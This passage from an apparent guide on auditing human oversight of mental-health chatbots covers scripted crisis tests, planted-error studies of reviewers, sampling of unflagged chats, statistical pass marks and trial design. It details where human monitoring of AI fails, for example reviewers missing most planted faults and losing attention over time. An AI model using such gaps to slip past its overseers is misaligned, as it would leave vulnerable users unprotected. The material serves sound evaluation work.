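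Staff can respond too strongly as well as too weakly. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) set the correct urgency level for each case in advance, then measured how many levels too high or too low each chatbot went. Human overseers can be scored the same way, but the two kinds of error should be kept separate. If they are averaged together, a reviewer who sends an ambulance to someone who needed a phone call and phones someone who needed an ambulance could have an average error of zero.

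### Running scripted conversations

1. Clinicians write conversations in which the danger is explicit, indirect or slow to develop. They add harmless ones that look alarming, such as a pupil's tragic short story.
2. For each conversation, they write down what a person should do, by when, and what would be excessive.
3. Testers open ordinary accounts and use them for everyday questions first. Adults play the children. If the test includes alerts to parents, testers link the accounts at least a day ahead, since new links may take hours to work.
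4. They run the conversations at different times, including 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Slow cases have to run at their real pace, because a detector that looks for weeks of late nights will find none in a script that someone pastes in one afternoon.
5. The team records the time and result of every stage, from flag to handback.
6. Clinicians who did not handle the cases compare each response with the plan.

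Existing tests of chatbots can help with the scripts. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes ten simulated users who differ in suicide risk and in how openly they disclose it. Each conversation lasts at most 20 turns or 4,000 words and ends with a reply from the chatbot, so that even a late disclosure gets an answer. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) reports a test of Ash that ran each combination of five psychiatric vulnerabilities and six kinds of conversation three times, for 90 chats of at most ten turns. These tests assess the chatbot's replies rather than the people overseeing it, and their conversations are too short to contain a decline like Owen's.

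**Example – Owen's messages as a test**

A tester types Owen's messages over three weeks, from an account linked to a colleague who plays his mother.

| Stage | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the last message | 11:40 p.m. | 11:40 p.m. |
| First reader opens the case | By 11:45 | 11:43 |
| Clinician opens the case | By 11:55 | 12:31 a.m. |
| Clinician writes to Owen | By midnight | 12:36 |
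| Clinician calls his mother | By 12:10 a.m. | 12:50, no answer |
| Clinician tries another contact | By 12:15 | Nobody tried |
| Someone checks on Owen | Wednesday | Nobody did |

The detector worked and the first reader was quick, but the service failed. The team can look for the cause by checking Gaube and colleagues' conditions for monitoring and intervention. Overseers must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They must also be able to act and have a suitable action available. Here the clinician was busy with other cases and the company had no second telephone number, so retraining the first readers would not help.

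No scripted test case should reach a crisis line, an ambulance service or the police. The phone numbers on test accounts should belong to the test team, and a colleague can play the dispatcher. Outside testers need the company's cooperation to arrange this, because staff who believe a script might send police to the tester's home. The console could store a hidden list of test accounts and redirect any emergency call about them to the colleague playing the dispatcher.

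Tests also take up the time of the company's own clinicians. In the control room with eight first readers, 60 scripted cases over four weeks would add about 3.5% to the clinicians' caseload. A test controller should withdraw a script if it delays help for a real user, then run it again at an equally busy time so that the results don't come mostly from quiet shifts.

### What a perfect score can prove

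The 3/*n* limit used earlier for the trials of AMIE and Mo also applies to scripted tests, though it is an approximation. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting that chance at 5% gives the exact limit:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the oversight misses none of 60 scripted cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. With no misses in 300 cases, it could be as high as about 1%. If it misses three of 60, the estimated miss rate is 5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

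Repeating a script adds less information than writing a new one. If a team runs 12 scripts five times each and the service always handles each script the same way, the team has only 12 independent cases. Even with no misses, the true miss rate could be 22%. These limits also apply only to conversations like the scripts, and real users will write things that no clinician thought of.

### How well overseers find planted errors

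Several recent studies tested overseers by planting errors in the material they review. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four drafts contained errors. On average, physicians missed two thirds of these, and only one physician dealt with all four. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

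More than a fifth of those drafts were faulty. Reviewers of a good chatbot see errors far more rarely, so they could well do worse than the physicians.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared overseers' confidence in their checking with their results. Thirty-six people each supervised a coding agent through six programming tasks, two of which contained a fault that passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 such faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the fault, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

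The researchers distinguish perceived oversight (how careful people think they were), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did to check) and effective oversight (whether they fixed the fault). For chat reviewers, the equivalent measures would be a staff questionnaire, a log of opened chats and the share of cases handled correctly, which is the only one of the three that shows whether users are safer.

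Time spent on a task indicated success better than confidence did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably indicate success. Programming skill helped, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference, so companies that choose frequent chatbot users as reviewers may not get better oversight.

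Participants' attention also seemed to fade quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These groups are small, but the pattern suggests that one test a year will not keep reviewers alert.

Other studies give a mixed picture:

- In three experiments, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check an AI agent's log of actions. With the standard log, participants missed small but important errors.
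- Clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of the omissions in a study cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). A chatbot that fails to mention a crisis line also makes an error of omission.
- Human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*. A garbled word is probably easier to spot than a fluent but harmful reply.

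None of these studies tested people who review therapy or children's chats, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks. A company can test its own reviewers by adding scripted cases to their normal queue. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. With one scripted case per shift, a reviewer would see about 20 a month. Staff should know about the scripted cases, and managers should use the results for training rather than punishment.

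### Reading chats that nobody flagged

Scripts and planted cases contain only dangers that somebody thought of. Clinicians have to read a random sample of unflagged chats, as Grow Therapy's clinicians do, to learn what the detector misses among real users. They should not know which chats the software flagged. In the Ash audit, Stamatis and colleagues hid both programs' results from the clinicians who read the random sample.

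If two of 1,000 unflagged chats are serious, the best estimate is 2,000 serious chats in every million. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from 240 to 7,200:

| Unflagged chats read | Serious chats found | Estimate per million | Plausible range (95% confidence) | Reading time at four minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | Up to 3,000 | 67 hours |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 240 to 7,200 | 67 hours |
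| 10,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 1,200 to 3,100 | 667 hours |

This uncertainty also affects the estimate of the detector's sensitivity. If staff confirmed 3,000 serious cases among the flagged chats, and another million chats had no flag, the two cases in the sample suggest that the detector catches 60% of serious chats. But the true figure could be anywhere from 29% to 93%.

Reading extra chats that scored just below the flagging threshold will find more missed cases per hour than reading a random sample. It cannot replace the random sample, because a user who writes in a private code may get a very low score. To find harm that develops slowly, clinicians need to sample users rather than chats and read several weeks of each person's history. Someone who writes as much as Owen produces an hour of reading per week, so reading three weeks of history for 100 such users would take 300 hours.

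Users whose chats raised no flag have a strong claim to privacy. The Ash audit included only users who had consented, and New York University's review board exempted it from some research rules because the researchers could not identify anyone. But users who consent may be more trusting or less distressed than those who refuse. A company can partly check for such differences by comparing how often its software flags each group.

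Anonymity also prevents staff from contacting a user whose chat shows an emergency. A company could have clinicians read the sample within a day and let one employee who isn't a reviewer identify a user in an emergency. It would have to explain this to users before asking for their consent. For children's chats, it should ask both the parent and the child, and leave out any child who refuses.

### Checklists or experiments

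*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test whether a company meets rules such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. One is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm, for example, that a stop button exists or that overseers have had training. The other is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers measure whether they notice bad outputs and override them correctly.

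Checklists require few resources, but a company can satisfy every item and still miss most emergencies. Experiments measure effectiveness directly, but they need specialists and their results may not apply elsewhere. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for instance whether to do so after every software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer.

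When people use a chatbot in distress, its human oversight should be tested live, even if it passes a checklist. Auditors can use a checklist to confirm that something exists, such as an on-call rota, but they need a live test to assess attention and judgment. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes both kinds of check. An auditor can confirm from documents that a company has defined its oversight arrangements, but has to watch the overseers at work to learn whether they can supervise the system and step in. According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), someone who approves every decision without real judgment is not an overseer.

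A test also needs a pass mark, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* points out that there is no objective standard for "safe enough". To check that a service misses fewer than 10% of cases, a regulator could require it to handle 29 independent cases with no misses. But a service that misses only 3% would fail that test more than half the time. Allowing up to four misses in 100 cases gives the same assurance, and the 3% service would pass 82% of the time. A larger test is more informative and fairer to careful companies.

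A small clinic cannot run 100 cases, but it can ask the supplier for results from a test of that size and test its own part of the oversight process. For example, it can schedule an alert for 3 a.m. to check whether the on-call clinician's telephone rings.

Buyers may have to insist on testing themselves. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until the AI Act's postponed high-risk duties begin, contracts will determine whether the human fallback is real, if anything does. A school or clinic could write the test, the pass mark and the right to repeat the test into its contract.

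### Whether oversight prevents harm

A service can pass all these tests without making users safer, for example if its calls frighten people away from help. The most convincing evidence would come from randomly assigning users, clinics or schools to different oversight arrangements and comparing what happens to the users.

Serious harm is so rare that such a trial would have to be enormous. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of users needed in each group is about:

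*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of users harmed under each arrangement. If one user in 1,000 needs hospital treatment for self-harm each year, and better oversight prevents a quarter of these cases, the trial needs about 220,000 users per group for a year. If the outcome is death and one user in 10,000 dies each year, it needs about 2.2 million per group. The largest platforms have enough users but usually don't know who later goes to hospital or dies, so they would need consent to follow people up or check health records.

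A trial that measures a more common outcome needs far fewer people. For example, about 95 cases per group are enough to detect a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of people in crisis whom staff reach. But reaching more people is only a step towards preventing harm, so researchers should also ask them later whether the contact helped.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study at Penda's primary care clinics in Kenya, shows how to compare arrangements using intermediate results. The roles were reversed, with software checking clinicians' decisions and raising red alerts about serious concerns. At first, the rate at which problems remained unresolved was 35% to 40%, whether or not clinicians saw the alerts. After Penda made the tool more reliable and actively encouraged its use, the rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the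 others. If the researchers had measured only the first weeks, they might have concluded that the alerts made no difference.

Hiding alerts about suicidal users to create a comparison group would be unacceptable. A trial could instead compare two responses that both seem reasonable, such as a counsellor's message and a telephone call. If a company can add only five schools a month to its control room, it could choose the order at random and compare the schools that have joined with those still waiting. The waiting schools would keep their existing protection.

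Companies already have some of the tools to test their oversight. According to *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, Grow Therapy compares new versions of its coach with the current one on safety and on clients' mood and progress towards their goals. It could compare oversight arrangements in a similar way, but it would need better evidence of clients' health than the tone of their messages.

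### Figures to ask for

Buyers, regulators and parent groups should ask an operator for these figures from the past year:

- how many different scripted cases testers ran, and how many got the right human action in time, with separate results for explicit, indirect and slow cases
- how many randomly chosen unflagged chats clinicians read, how many were serious, and the plausible range for the whole service
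- the median time from message to human action, the slowest 5% of times, and both figures for nights and weekends
- how many cases got no human action at all
- how many planted cases reviewers wrongly dismissed
- how many harmless users staff interrupted, reported to a contact or reported to the police
- how often staff reached the person they were trying to contact
- how many users the operator knows to have died or been seriously injured, and how many of them its software had flagged
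- when the chatbot, detector or staffing last changed, and whether anyone repeated the tests afterwards
- who ran the tests and who paid for them.
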